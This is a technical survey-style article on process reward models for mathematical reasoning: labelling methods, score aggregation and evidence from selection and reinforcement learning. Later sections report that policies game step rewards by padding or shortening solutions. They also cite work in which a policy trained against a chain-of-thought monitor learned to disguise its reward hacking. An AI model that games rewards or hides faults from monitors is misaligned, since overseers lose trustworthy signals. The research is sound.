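Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained an outcome model and a process model on GSM8K that differed mainly in their labels. Both predicted "correct" or "incorrect" after every step. The outcome model's label for every step was whether the solution's final answer matched the key, while the process model's label was whether all the steps so far were correct. To produce the process labels, annotators read the problem, a reference solution and the policy's solution, and marked the first major mistake. The team labelled every step before the mistake correct and every step from there on incorrect. After discarding about a fifth of the data, they had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Because this was so little data, they started the process model from the outcome model's parameters.

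Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected far more labels on MATH, a set of competition problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote the solutions. To qualify, labelers had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75 percent of the time on a 30-question screening test. They saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because the team didn't want to bias them towards one method.

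For about 95 percent of PRM800K, labelers worked through a complete solution and stopped at the first bad step. The team retrained the PRM between rounds of collection. They mostly chose solutions with wrong final answers that their best PRM so far had rated highly, because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. As a result, only 14 percent of the solutions in the dataset end in a correct answer, though 73 percent of the labelled steps are correct.

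Each step in PRM800K is labelled positive, negative or neutral. Lightman and colleagues define "neutral" in two ways. In the main text, it covers ambiguous steps, such as one that is subtly misleading or a poor idea that is technically valid. In the labelling instructions, it covers steps that are correct, reasonable and easily checked but don't move the solution forward, and anything worse is negative. A subtly misleading step is therefore neutral under the first definition and negative under the second. Anyone who reduces the labels to right or wrong has to decide how to treat the neutral steps.

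### Correct steps and promising steps

The labelers judged whether a step was correct. A step label can instead record whether the step is likely to lead to the right answer, a distinction also made in the survey by Liu and colleagues. For example, a solution to the cookie problem might begin by noting that 16 people are four more than a dozen, which is true but doesn't bring the answer any closer. Conversely, Response C's addition makes no sense as reasoning, but anyone who continues from it will answer 6.

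A reward model trained on correctness labels scores whether a step is correct as written. If the labels instead record the chance of success, the model predicts how likely the solution is to succeed, like a value model in reinforcement learning. That prediction also depends on which policy will finish the solution, because a correct step on a hard problem gives a strong policy a good chance of success but leaves a weak one with almost none.

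Uesato and colleagues combined the two meanings when they told annotators that a major mistake was either an incorrect statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. A true statement that commits the solver to a dead end therefore counts as a mistake. BiRM, a model in Zheng and colleagues' survey, estimates both the correctness of the steps so far and the probability of future success.

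### Labels from completed solutions

Human labels cost a lot, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with a sampling procedure. They cut a solution off after a given step and had a language model, the completer, finish it several times. A rule-based checker then compared each final answer with the key. Estimating a probability by repeated random sampling is known as Monte Carlo estimation, so researchers call the results Monte Carlo labels. Each step can have one of two:

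- Soft label: the share of completions that reach the right answer.
- Hard label: 1 if any completion reaches the right answer, and 0 if none does.

Suppose a solution to Beth's problem makes a mistake in its third step, and the completer finishes it eight times from each point.

| Step | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label | Is the step correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two dozen is 24 cookies a batch | 6 | 0.75 | 1 | Yes |
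| 2. Four batches make 96 cookies | 5 | 0.63 | 1 | Yes |
| 3. With Beth, 17 people share the cookies | 1 | 0.13 | 1 | No |

After step three, seven completions divide by 17 and fail. One goes back to the question, divides by 16 and gets the correct answer, 6, so the hard label is 1. The hard labels therefore mark all three steps as correct, even though step three is wrong. The soft labels drop sharply at step three, but they also differ between the two correct steps, at 0.75 and 0.63. That gap is one completion, less than the typical sampling error of about 0.15 with eight completions.

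More completions make the hard rule worse at catching errors. If the completer recovers from a mistake one time in ten, the chance that at least one completion succeeds is 34 percent with four completions and 57 percent with eight. Math-Shepherd reports this effect on 160 steps labelled by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were 86 percent accurate at four completions and less accurate with more. The soft labels moved closer to the human ones as completions increased. But verifiers trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well, and Math-Shepherd used hard labels from eight completions, partly because they fit a standard language-model training pipeline. The resulting dataset covers about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

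A stricter hard rule, such as at least two successes, would catch the mistake in the cookie example. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Qwen, Alibaba's language model group, tested stricter rules on three million examples in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. The trained PRMs got worse as the threshold rose, so the looser rule can still be the best one available despite its mistake in the cookie example. The likely reason is that a completer often fails on hard problems even from a correct step, so a strict rule would mislabel many correct steps to catch a few more wrong ones.

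Zheng and colleagues' survey misdescribes Math-Shepherd as validating steps with "symbolic tools and consistency-checking heuristics". Math-Shepherd labels steps using only final answers, and no tool examines the steps themselves. A label of 1 means that a language model reached the right answer at least once when continuing from that step, but readers of the survey might assume that the step itself passed a check.

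### Searching for the first error

Labelling this way takes a lot of computation because every step needs its own completions. A 16-step solution with eight completions per step needs 128 completions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which needs fewer completions because it searches for the first error by repeatedly halving the solution.

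The algorithm cuts the solution at the midpoint and runs completions from there. If any of them succeeds, it treats the first half as sound and searches the second. If none succeeds, it searches the first half. In the paper's worked example, a quarter of the completions succeed after step four and half succeed after step six, so the error comes after step six. None succeeds after step seven, so step seven must be the first error. The search took three rounds of completions, while checking each step in turn would have taken seven. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so 16 steps take about four rounds.

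The search assumes that completions never succeed from a wrong step or fail from a right one. If it misses an error, it also labels another step as the first error. Suppose the solution to the cookie problem has a fourth step, which divides 96 by 17 and answers 5 with 11 left over. The search first checks completions from step two, finds successes and moves on to step three. There it finds the one lucky success, so it labels step four as the first error, although the arithmetic in step four is right and the mistake is in step three.

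OmegaPRM also saves effort by keeping every completion. Each one is a new solution that shares its opening with others, so the collection forms a tree, and the algorithm can search any branch for its first error. It decides which branch to search next partly by a formula:

priority = α^(1 − s) × β^(length / L)

Here s is the share of successful completions from the point where the branch starts, L is a constant, and α and β lie between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a branch that starts where 90 percent of completions succeed gets a factor of 0.93, compared with 0.57 where 20 percent succeed. The algorithm looks for wrong answers that begin where the policy normally does well, since the policy could have avoided those mistakes. Another term favours parts of the tree that the algorithm has rarely visited. Luo and colleagues collected more than 1.5 million step labels this way. The tree also supplies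 alternative next steps after the same opening, which suits the Bradley-Terry loss.

### What Qwen found wrong with Monte Carlo labels

The Qwen team built its first PRMs with Math-Shepherd's method and found that they were poor at locating errors. To find out whether the labels were the cause, the team trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter base on labels from different sources. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which the model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM identifies the first wrong step and the share of correct solutions in which it correctly finds no error.

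| Source of step labels | Training samples | F1, grade-school problems | F1, Olympiad problems | F1, average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 13.7 | 28.9 |
| Completions, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.4 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 39.4 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 50.7 | 56.5 |

The two middle rows give the best comparison because they cover the same solutions and differ only in the labels. The human labels cover different problems and a different policy's solutions, so their lead may not come from the labels alone. Training on labels from completions produced the best PRM on grade-school problems, but both PRMs trained this way failed on Olympiad problems. The one trained on Math-Shepherd's data accepted 94 percent of the correct Olympiad solutions but located only 7 percent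 of the errors. The one trained on Qwen's data located 13 percent of the errors but accepted only 41 percent of the correct solutions.

Zhang and colleagues at Qwen blamed the Monte Carlo method, because it scores an existing step by what the model completing the solution might do next. They also had a 72-billion-parameter language model check each step of each solution, and kept a solution only if the two sets of labels agreed on where the error was. About 40 percent of the 860,000 samples met this condition. A PRM trained on them was about as good at finding errors as one trained on all the language model's labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels.

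The final models suggest that the completions improved accuracy as well as saving training time, though the result above might suggest otherwise on its own. Qwen's released 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on filtered data, has an average F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench. The judge that helped to label its data is about ten times larger but scores 61.2. The released model could hardly have become better than the judge at finding errors by copying the judge's mistakes.

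Filtering also gave hard labels a substantial advantage over soft labels. On unfiltered data the two did about equally well, as the Math-Shepherd team had found, and the Qwen team thinks noise hid the difference. A correct step should score 1, so a soft label of 0.63 trains the model to score it too low.

### Formal proofs as labels

Proof software can label steps without human annotators or completions. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) introduces FOVER, which has language models answer formal logic and theorem-proving tasks. The logic solver Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle then mark the steps that contain errors. These labels are accurate and cost much less than human labels or completions. They record whether a step is correct, not whether it is promising.

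The software can only check reasoning written in a language it can read, which rules out solutions in ordinary English, including all the responses to Beth's problem. A PRM trained on the resulting dataset, FoVER-40K, therefore has to transfer what it learned from formal tasks to informal ones. The paper reports that such PRMs beat baseline PRMs on average on widely used reasoning benchmarks. How far this transfer can go is still a research question, which *VeriBound* (2026) studies through mathematical bounds on how well PRMs trained with formal tools generalise.

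### Step scores from outcome labels

Some developers train PRMs without step labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) shows that training an outcome reward model on labels for whole responses can also yield a PRM, which the paper calls an implicit PRM. The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation illustrates how a score for a whole response can contain scores for its steps. This reward is a scaled log-ratio of the response's probabilities after and before training. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and each step's score is the sum over its own tokens. With a scaling constant of 1, a step that training made 1.5 times as likely contributes 0.41, and a step that it made half as likely contributes −0.69.

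On MATH, the implicit PRM outperformed a Math-Shepherd-style baseline trained on more than 38 times as much data. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the implicit PRM's training did not improve it further. Those labels also come from final answers, so they may have added little information beyond the outcome labels.

Other methods also get step scores from outcomes. *FreePRM* (2025) describes OVM, which is trained with squared error to predict how promising an unfinished solution is, using only whether the finished solution was right. According to Zheng and colleagues, FreePRM itself derives provisional step labels from whether the outcome is correct.

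It is less clear whether such scores can locate a mistake. Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome model's predictions agreed more closely with human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on, though they warn that this may be specific to GSM8K. The Qwen team measured an average F1 of about 31 on ProcessBench for EurusPRM, a pair of 7-billion-parameter PRMs built with the implicit method. Their own PRM of the same size, trained on PRM800K, scored 56.5. An implicit PRM may well be good at choosing between finished solutions but poor at finding where a solution went wrong.

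### PRMs that write out their checks

A generative PRM writes a check of each step before scoring it. In many such models, according to Zheng and colleagues, the score is the probability of "yes" against "no" when the model gives its verdict, much as in GenRM. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) notes that many of these models are pretrained language models with a prompt and no further training. For those that learn from examples, Zheng and colleagues' survey gives a plausible general objective, which adds a loss for reproducing a reference check to the cross-entropy loss on the step's label. This training requires both a written check and a label for each step.

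A generative PRM can be trained on a small number of examples. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) introduces ThinkPRM, which was made by fine-tuning four models that already wrote long chains of reasoning. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the training data was 1,000 synthetic examples of verification containing 8,000 step labels. On ProcessBench, ThinkPRM beat discriminative PRMs trained on about a hundred times as many labels by up to 8 F1 points. This may be because the base models could already check mathematics and needed the examples mainly to learn the format. Zheng and colleagues report that GenPRM, another generative PRM, can write a check as code as well as prose. For step two of Beth's problem, the code could multiply 4 by 24.

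### From step scores to one score

Best-of-N needs one number for each solution, so developers have to combine the step scores. The common choices are the product of all the scores, the lowest score and the last score. These methods can rank the same two solutions differently, as these made-up scores show.

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Lowest | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60, 0.80, 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.60 | **0.97** |
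| Y | 0.85, 0.85, 0.80 | **0.58** | **0.80** | 0.80 |

If the scores estimate whether each step is correct, Y is the better choice, because X probably has a mistake in its first step. If they estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, X is better, because by its last step it is almost sure to succeed, despite an uncertain start.

The right way to combine step scores into a score for the whole solution depends on the labels. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first error, so each of their scores estimates the chance that a step is correct when all earlier steps are correct. Multiplying these chances gives the probability that the whole solution is correct. Uesato and colleagues used labels that cover all the steps so far, so the last score estimates whether the whole solution is correct, and a product would count the early steps several times. Scores learned from completions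 shouldn't be multiplied either, because each one estimates the same final outcome.

Zhang and colleagues at Qwen tested the rules for combining step scores in best-of-8. For PRMs trained on completions, the last score worked significantly better than the product or the lowest score. For PRMs trained on labels from people or a judge, the product and the lowest score worked better. Math-Shepherd used the lowest score with its Monte Carlo labels, so its results may understate what its PRM could do.

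Among PRMs with suitable labels, the choice between the product and the lowest step score matters less. Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2 percent of their 500 test problems with the product and 77.6 percent with the lowest score. When they treated neutral steps as negative, the figures were 77.4 and 77.8 percent. The best and worst of these results differ by four problems. The product is slightly biased against long solutions, because every extra step multiplies the total by a number below one. Four steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.81, while twelve have a product of 0.54.

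Using the last step's score to rate a response loses much of what distinguishes a PRM from an outcome reward model. Using the lowest score can have the same effect without the developer noticing. In four of the open PRMs that the Qwen team examined, including Math-Shepherd's, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40 percent of responses. The final step usually contains the answer, so these PRMs were largely scoring answers.

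### What counts as a step?

All of these methods assume that someone has divided the solution into steps, usually by a formatting rule. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their policy to start each step on a new line, and the Qwen team split solutions at blank lines. The number of scores then depends on layout. If a policy writes its whole solution to the cookie problem as one paragraph, a PRM gives it one score and works as an outcome reward model. If the policy spreads the same solution over twelve short lines, the product rule penalises it for having more steps. AdaptiveStep, an alternative in Zheng and colleagues' survey, places the boundaries according to the model's confidence. Another alternative, Q-RM, uses a loss on individual tokens and so needs no boundaries.

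In code, line breaks are a poor way to divide reasoning into steps. A line that opens a loop is neither right nor wrong until the rest of the loop exists, and a unit test can only run a complete piece of code. Zheng and colleagues report that CodePRM gets its step labels by running code during a tree search. DreamPRM-Code, which *VeriBound* cites, treats each function as a step and corrects the labels. A function is a natural unit because a test can run it separately, but a long function can contain many decisions, and giving them all one score brings back the problem that PRMs were meant to solve.

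Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, make it harder to label steps as well as to divide the text into steps. These models often make a mistake and later correct it. Stopping at the first error, as the PRM800K labelers did, would leave most of such a trace unlabeled, including the correction.

Labels based on completions fail in the opposite way. *Athena* (2025), which is about PRMs for problems with images as well as text, reports a preliminary test in which a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote the completions. The model recovered from wrong steps so often that more than 98 percent of steps were labeled "correct", so a PRM could match the labels almost perfectly by approving every step. The paper leaves open whether a PRM should check the intermediate steps of such models at all. *VeriBound* also cites ReasonFlux-PRM, a 2025 model designed for long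 chains of thought that considers the whole trajectory. A PRM for these traces has to distinguish mistakes that the policy later repairs from mistakes that carry through to the answer, and labels that mark only the first error don't record this difference.

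## Do process reward models give better answers and better-trained models?

Step labels for a PRM cost more than whole-solution labels for an ORM. The extra cost is worthwhile if the PRM picks better answers from a fixed policy's outputs or trains a better policy. The evidence that PRMs pick better answers is fairly good, though most of it comes from old models. The evidence that they train better policies is mixed.

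### Choosing among finished solutions

Uesato and colleagues compared an outcome reward model (ORM) with a process reward model (PRM) on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A 70-billion-parameter policy wrote 96 solutions to each of the 1,319 test problems, and the reward model estimated each solution's chance of being correct. They then added up the estimates for solutions with the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total. The chosen answer was wrong on 14.8 percent of problems with the ORM and 14.1 percent with the PRM, a difference of about nine problems.

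Human raters also checked the reasoning behind 200 correct answers from each system and found mistakes in 4.4 percent of the ORM's choices and 3.5 percent of the PRM's, a difference of about two solutions. The figures were 8.3 and 6.5 percent when one rater's objection counted as a mistake, and 0.6 and 0.5 percent when both raters had to object. This sample is too small to show that the PRM reduced step errors, although Liu and colleagues cite the results as a reduction. Using either reward model had a larger effect, since 11.4 percent of the correct answers chosen by a plain majority vote had flawed reasoning.

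Lightman and colleagues found a wider gap on competition problems from MATH. A policy fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and each reward model picked one solution per problem. The PRM's choice was right on 78.2 percent of problems and the ORM's on 72.4 percent, a difference of 29 problems. The PRM's lead grew as more solutions were sampled. However, the two models were trained on different data. The ORM saw about ten times as many solutions, all drawn at random, while most of the PRM's data consisted of wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly.

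The team therefore ran a matched comparison with smaller models, whose pretraining had used about 200 times less compute. All the reward models in it learned from the same solutions, and only the source of the labels differed:

- the large PRM's verdict on each step
- the large PRM's verdict on the whole solution
- a check of the final answer

Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size in best-of-500 selection. Labelling whole solutions with the large PRM also worked better than checking final answers, which accepts any solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

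Lightman and colleagues use the same experiment to explain the near tie on GSM8K. They found that a small amount of step supervision works about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions. The PRM also outperformed the other methods on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, solving 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for the ORM and 61.3 percent for a majority vote. Each method chose from 100 solutions per question. The ORM did worse than the majority vote on all three Advanced Placement exams, including calculus, where it scored 68.9 percent and the vote scored 80.0 percent.

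Liu and colleagues collect later results from the Math-Shepherd team, Snell and colleagues, and Setlur and colleagues, and also conclude that PRMs consistently outperform ORMs. The table gives the share of problems solved.

| Study | Policy | Selection method | ORM (percent) | PRM (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Llama 2 70B | Best-of-256 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| Math-Shepherd | Llemma 34B | Best-of-256 | 43.7 | 46.0 |
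| Math-Shepherd | DeepSeek 67B | Best-of-256 | 45.3 | 47.0 |
| Snell and colleagues | PaLM 2-S | Weighted best-of-2,048 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| Setlur and colleagues | Gemma 2B | Best-of-N with ORM, beam search with PRM | 20.0 | 28.0 |
| Setlur and colleagues | Gemma 9B | Best-of-N with ORM, beam search with PRM | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Setlur and colleagues | Gemma 27B | Best-of-N with ORM, beam search with PRM | 53.0 | 57.0 |

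Liu and colleagues read the values in the last four rows off plots. The last three rows change the search method as well as the reward model, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from scoring steps. In the Math-Shepherd rows, which give a cleaner comparison, the PRM's lead shrinks from 4.1 points to 1.7 as the ORM's results improve, though three policies are too few to establish a trend.

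All of these policies are now old, and none is a reasoning model. By 2026, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters could solve 74.9 percent of a set of 500 MATH problems in a single attempt, close to what Lightman and colleagues got by choosing among 1,860 attempts per problem from a GPT-4 policy. On GSM8K and MATH, better selection could help a strong policy with only a few problems.

For stronger policies, Liu and colleagues cite two papers, including *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) by Feng and colleagues, on the outputs of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Final-answer accuracy was at least 3.3 percent higher when such a model's own internal signals ranked its solutions than when a separate PRM did. This is evidence against using an external PRM on text unlike its training data, but not against scoring steps, because the self-evaluating model scores steps too.

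### Guiding a search

A PRM can also guide a solution while the policy writes it. In greedy search, the policy proposes several next steps, the PRM picks the highest-scoring one, and the policy continues from there. Beam search keeps several partial solutions. With a beam of four and eight proposals for each, the PRM scores 32 partial solutions and the search keeps the best four. Other methods, such as Monte Carlo tree search, can return to a branch they left earlier. Liu and colleagues recommend pruning methods when speed matters and backtracking when the task is complex and errors have serious consequences.

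They also write that ORMs may not be applicable to searches that prune partial solutions. But an ORM that makes a prediction at every token can score a partial solution, and their own survey lists GRACE, which uses an ORM for greedy search.

When a PRM guides a beam search, pruning makes its scoring errors permanent. If the search takes ten steps and the PRM has a 5 percent chance at each step of dropping the last correct partial solution, only about 60 percent of searches will still contain a correct path at the end. In best-of-N, the policy finishes every solution even if one step gets a bad score. This may be why Uesato and colleagues found in early experiments that picking the best step each time raised the final-answer error by 1 to 2 percent compared with ranking whole solutions. Guiding a search with a PRM helps only if its scores for partial solutions are reliable.

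### Training a policy on step scores

Lightman and colleagues deliberately left reinforcement learning out of their study. Uesato and colleagues included a mild form of it called expert iteration. In each of up to five rounds, the policy wrote candidates, the reward model picked the best, and the team fine-tuned the policy on those choices. The ORM picked from 96 complete solutions, while the PRM picked from 96 candidates for each next step, for up to 15 steps.

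The two policies had almost the same error rates. With the ORM, 12.7 percent of final answers were wrong and 3.4 percent of correct answers had flawed working, compared with 12.9 and 3.8 percent with the PRM. The team also compared a learned reward model with a rule-based checker. They trained two policies that had seen no worked solutions beyond five examples in the prompt, one on solutions that passed an answer check and the other on solutions that the ORM preferred. An ORM picked the final answers for both. The policy trained with the checker had flawed working in 12.4 percent of its correct answers, compared with 5.5 percent for the policy trained with the ORM. Both figures are uncertain because the raters disagreed, but the policy trained with the ORM also had fewer wrong final answers, 13.8 percent compared with 16.6 percent.

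Several later teams report that step scores do help. Math-Shepherd used its PRM's score for each step as the reward in proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Liu and colleagues report that a PRM trained only on easier problems could also supply the reward for harder ones. The resulting policy reached 34.0 percent accuracy, compared with 31.4 percent for supervised fine-tuning on the full dataset and 33.0 percent for the best earlier reinforcement learning result.

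Other methods keep an outcome reward and add step scores to it. PRIME updates an implicit PRM on the current policy's outputs during training, and gives the policy a reward for each token as well as for the outcome. In the PURE experiments, combining process rewards with a rule-based check gave higher accuracy in mathematics.

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) ran a more detailed test in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on the hardest problems in MATH. The baseline policy learned only from whether its final answers were right, with up to 16 attempts per problem. The other policy, trained with a method called PROGRS, made at most eight attempts and also received scores from a frozen 7-billion-parameter PRM. The results are averages over ten random seeds.

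| Test | Answer check only, 16 attempts (percent) | Answer check and PRM (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 69.7 | 74.9 (8 attempts) |
| AMC 2023 | 52.0 | 59.0 (8 attempts) |
| MinervaMath | 18.8 | 23.6 (4 attempts) |

PROGRS also did better on the harder AIME contests, but accuracy was low and the results varied so much that the team calls them directional. Fewer attempts don't necessarily mean less computation, because a PRM with almost five times as many parameters as the policy had to process every attempt. The experiment also can't show whether a much stronger policy would learn anything from such a PRM.

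DeepSeek-R1 is the main counterexample. Liu and colleagues cite its developers' work as evidence that outcome rewards alone may be enough, and as one of three studies that found PRMs more vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task better. That work used rule-based rewards, so it shows that a strong policy can learn without a PRM, but not that an ORM trains a policy as well as a PRM does.

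Feng and colleagues argue that a policy trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems also learns to judge steps. If so, an external PRM would have less to add as training proceeds, though a policy that can judge steps may still write bad ones.

### How a policy exploits step scores

A policy can exploit step scores by changing how many steps it writes. Liu and colleagues report studies in which policies added many correct but unnecessary steps, and others in which they wrote extremely few. Neither behavior made the answers more accurate.

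How developers combine the step scores determines which of these raises the reward. The table uses made-up scores for three solutions to the problem about Beth's cookies, whose right answer is 6. The first is correct and takes three steps, which score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.90. The second makes response B's mistake of counting one dozen cookies to a batch, and its steps score 0.30, 0.90 and 0.90. It also adds six true but useless lines, such as "there are 16 people", which score 0.97 each. The third is the single line "each person gets 3", which the PRM scores at 0.80.

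| Solution | Sum | Product | Product, adjusted for length | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, three steps | 2.65 | 0.69 | **0.88** | **0.85** |
| Wrong, padded to nine steps | **7.92** | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Wrong, one line | 0.80 | **0.80** | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The sum rewards every extra line, so the padded wrong solution wins easily. The product is biased against long solutions, which Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) point out in *PSPO* teaches the policy to write fewer steps. They adjust for length by taking the t-th root of the product for a solution with t steps. This puts the correct solution first in the table, but it rewards padding again. With twelve filler lines instead of six, the wrong solution would score 0.89 and win.

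To deal with this, Li and colleagues multiply the adjusted score by a curve that depends on the number of steps and can rise to a peak at a preferred length, then fall. They report better results than mainstream models on six numerical reasoning datasets. But a single curve applies the same preferred length to every problem in the dataset, so it gives a solution credit for having the usual length whether or not it needs that many steps.

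Liu and colleagues describe two other fixes, called Clip and Delta. Clip limits how much reward high-scoring steps can accumulate. If the limit is zero, good steps earn nothing and bad steps are penalized, so padding an answer no longer increases its reward. But the policy can still avoid all penalties by writing almost nothing.

Delta rewards the change in score from one step to the next. If the scores are 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, the rewards after the first step are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0.2. They add up to 0.3, the last score minus the first, and adding 50 filler steps that left the score at 0.7 would not change the total. But Delta depends heavily on the last score, so a policy that ends with a convincing wrong answer still gets a high reward.

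This helps explain a disagreement about which kind of reward model is easier to exploit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates PRMs as harder to hack than ORMs, while Liu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues rate them as easier. The guide justifies step rewards with potential-based reward shaping, a method that adds the change in some measure of progress to the original reward and provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof covers differences between scores, as in Delta, but not the sum of raw PRM scores, which a model can raise by padding its answer. However, a PRM can give a low score to a lucky answer like response C, which supports the guide's rating.

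PURE uses the lowest step score as the reward and suppresses the rest. Padding can't raise the lowest score, so the padded solution in the table falls to 0.30, but an extra step can lower that score. If the correct solution included one more explanatory step that the PRM scored at 0.78, the one-line wrong answer would get a higher reward.

Length debiasing changes the reward model instead of the rule for combining scores. CoLD adds an explicit penalty for length and trains the PRM together with a second model that estimates how much of each score comes from length alone. This addresses the cause more directly, but its success depends on how accurate that estimate is.

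Even after the bias towards length is removed, a PRM can reward fluent mistakes. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues describe a policy that had to maximise an algebraic expression in four variables. It assumed that all four were equal and answered 3/4, but the true maximum is about 0.81. The PRM gave the whole solution 0.736 because the working was orderly and each step looked plausible.

PROGRS limits the damage by centring the scores of wrong solutions:

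reward signal = outcome signal + λ × (PRM score − average PRM score of the wrong attempts)

The subtraction applies only to wrong attempts, and λ sets the weight of the PRM. The wrong attempts at this problem averaged 0.643, so the fluent one kept a bonus of only 0.093. On average, wrong attempts gain nothing from the PRM, although those with above-average scores still gain while the others lose. If every attempt at a problem is wrong, the outcome signal is zero and the PRM scores alone determine which wrong solution the policy is trained to imitate.

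Centring, as Rezaei Ravari and colleagues do it, changes the average direction of training, and this is probably why it helps. They subtract the average only from wrong attempts, which removes a push towards being wrong more often. They argue that centring leaves the average direction unchanged and only makes training less noisy, which would be true if they subtracted the average from every attempt.

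Other methods use the outcome to decide when step scores count. Posterior-GRPO, a method for code, adds the process reward only if the program is correct. PROF trains on correct solutions that the PRM rates highly and on wrong ones that it rates poorly, and drops the rest. All of these methods need a reliable judgement of the outcome, so they help little when developers want a PRM because they have no answer key.

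Training a policy on a judge's scores of its reasoning can also teach it to hide its faults. Baker and colleagues, whom Liu and colleagues cite, had a simpler model monitor a policy's chain of thought and included the monitor's scores in the training objective. The policy could learn to disguise its reward hacking instead of stopping it. A PRM also rewards the text of the reasoning, so a rising step score doesn't by itself show that the reasoning improved.

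### When outcome labels are enough in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether learning from outcomes needs many more examples than learning from steps. Their process data includes a reward for every step, while their outcome data includes only the total of each solution's step rewards. Their method fits a function that assigns rewards to steps so that they add up to the recorded totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards with this function and passes the completed data to any algorithm that needs them.

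Their theorem limits how far this learned function can misjudge the quality of a policy. With high probability, and up to a constant:

error ≤ H^(3/2) × √[ C × log(|R| / δ) / n ]

Here n is the number of solutions with outcome labels, H is the number of steps in a solution, |R| is the number of reward functions the method can choose from, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage, which is how well the data represent the policy under evaluation. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and steps, of how often that policy takes a step to how often the policy that produced the data takes it. If the first policy takes some step half the time and the second takes it 5 percent of the time, C is at least 10.

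Earlier analyses used the same ratio for whole solutions, where it can be far larger. If each of ten steps is twice as likely under the new policy, the whole solution is 1,024 times as likely. The ratio for single steps can stay near 2 only if many different solutions pass through the same situations, as many games of chess pass through the same position.

A language model's situation is normally all the text so far, and only one sequence of steps leads to any given text. The ratio at the last step is then the ratio for the whole solution, so C is 1,024 again. The standard guarantees for learning from step labels depend on the same C, so this doesn't favour them. The guarantee is weak for both kinds of data unless the analysis treats different texts as the same situation, such as all the ways of writing that Beth has 96 cookies.

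The theorem also allows for step labels to help in practice. Because the error grows with H^(3/2), keeping it constant when solutions become twice as long can take up to eight times as many examples. Jia and colleagues disregard such increases when they call the two kinds of supervision equivalent "up to polynomial factors in horizon". They suggest that any gap seen in experiments probably comes from the algorithms. Lightman and colleagues' matched comparison is compatible with the theorem, which doesn't rule out a large advantage for step labels at realistic data sizes.

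The theorem also assumes that the true step rewards are among the functions the method can choose from, and that the outcome equals their sum. It measures a policy's quality by expected total reward, so if the outcome label only records the final answer, a correct answer reached by luck counts as much as one reached by sound reasoning. The theorem therefore does not apply to the reasoning errors that Uesato and colleagues measured.

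Jia and colleagues also study the case where developers can check answers or complete partial solutions during training. They prove that any policy's advantage function can serve as an optimal PRM. The advantage of a step is the expected result after taking it minus the expected result before. If a policy succeeds 90 percent of the time from some point but 80 percent of the time after a particular step, a PRM trained on the chance of success would score that step at 0.8, even though its advantage is −0.1. Jia and colleagues show that rewarding the chance of success itself can lead to worse policies, which supports rewarding differences between scores, at least for PRMs whose scores estimate the chance of success.

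### The surveys' disagreement about training

Liu and colleagues write in their summary that PRMs "do not outperform ORMs on online RL", meaning reinforcement learning in which the policy trains on responses it has just written. They suggest this is because PRMs have too little training data. The body of their survey more cautiously describes the need for PRMs as "under debate" and cites Math-Shepherd and PURE as studies that found a benefit. It also offers a different explanation, that step signals may add little because outcome signals already contain most of the information.

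Zheng and colleagues say that PRMs can "significantly improve RL training across reasoning-heavy tasks". They cite work on mathematics, code, database queries and question answering with retrieved documents, but give no figures for any of it.

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing PRMs with different things. Much of the evidence Liu and colleagues give about "ORMs" here concerns rule-based checkers, as in DeepSeek-R1. A checker is much harder to beat than a learned ORM, because a policy can't get reward from it with a persuasive wrong answer. Many of the successful methods add a PRM to the checker instead of replacing it.

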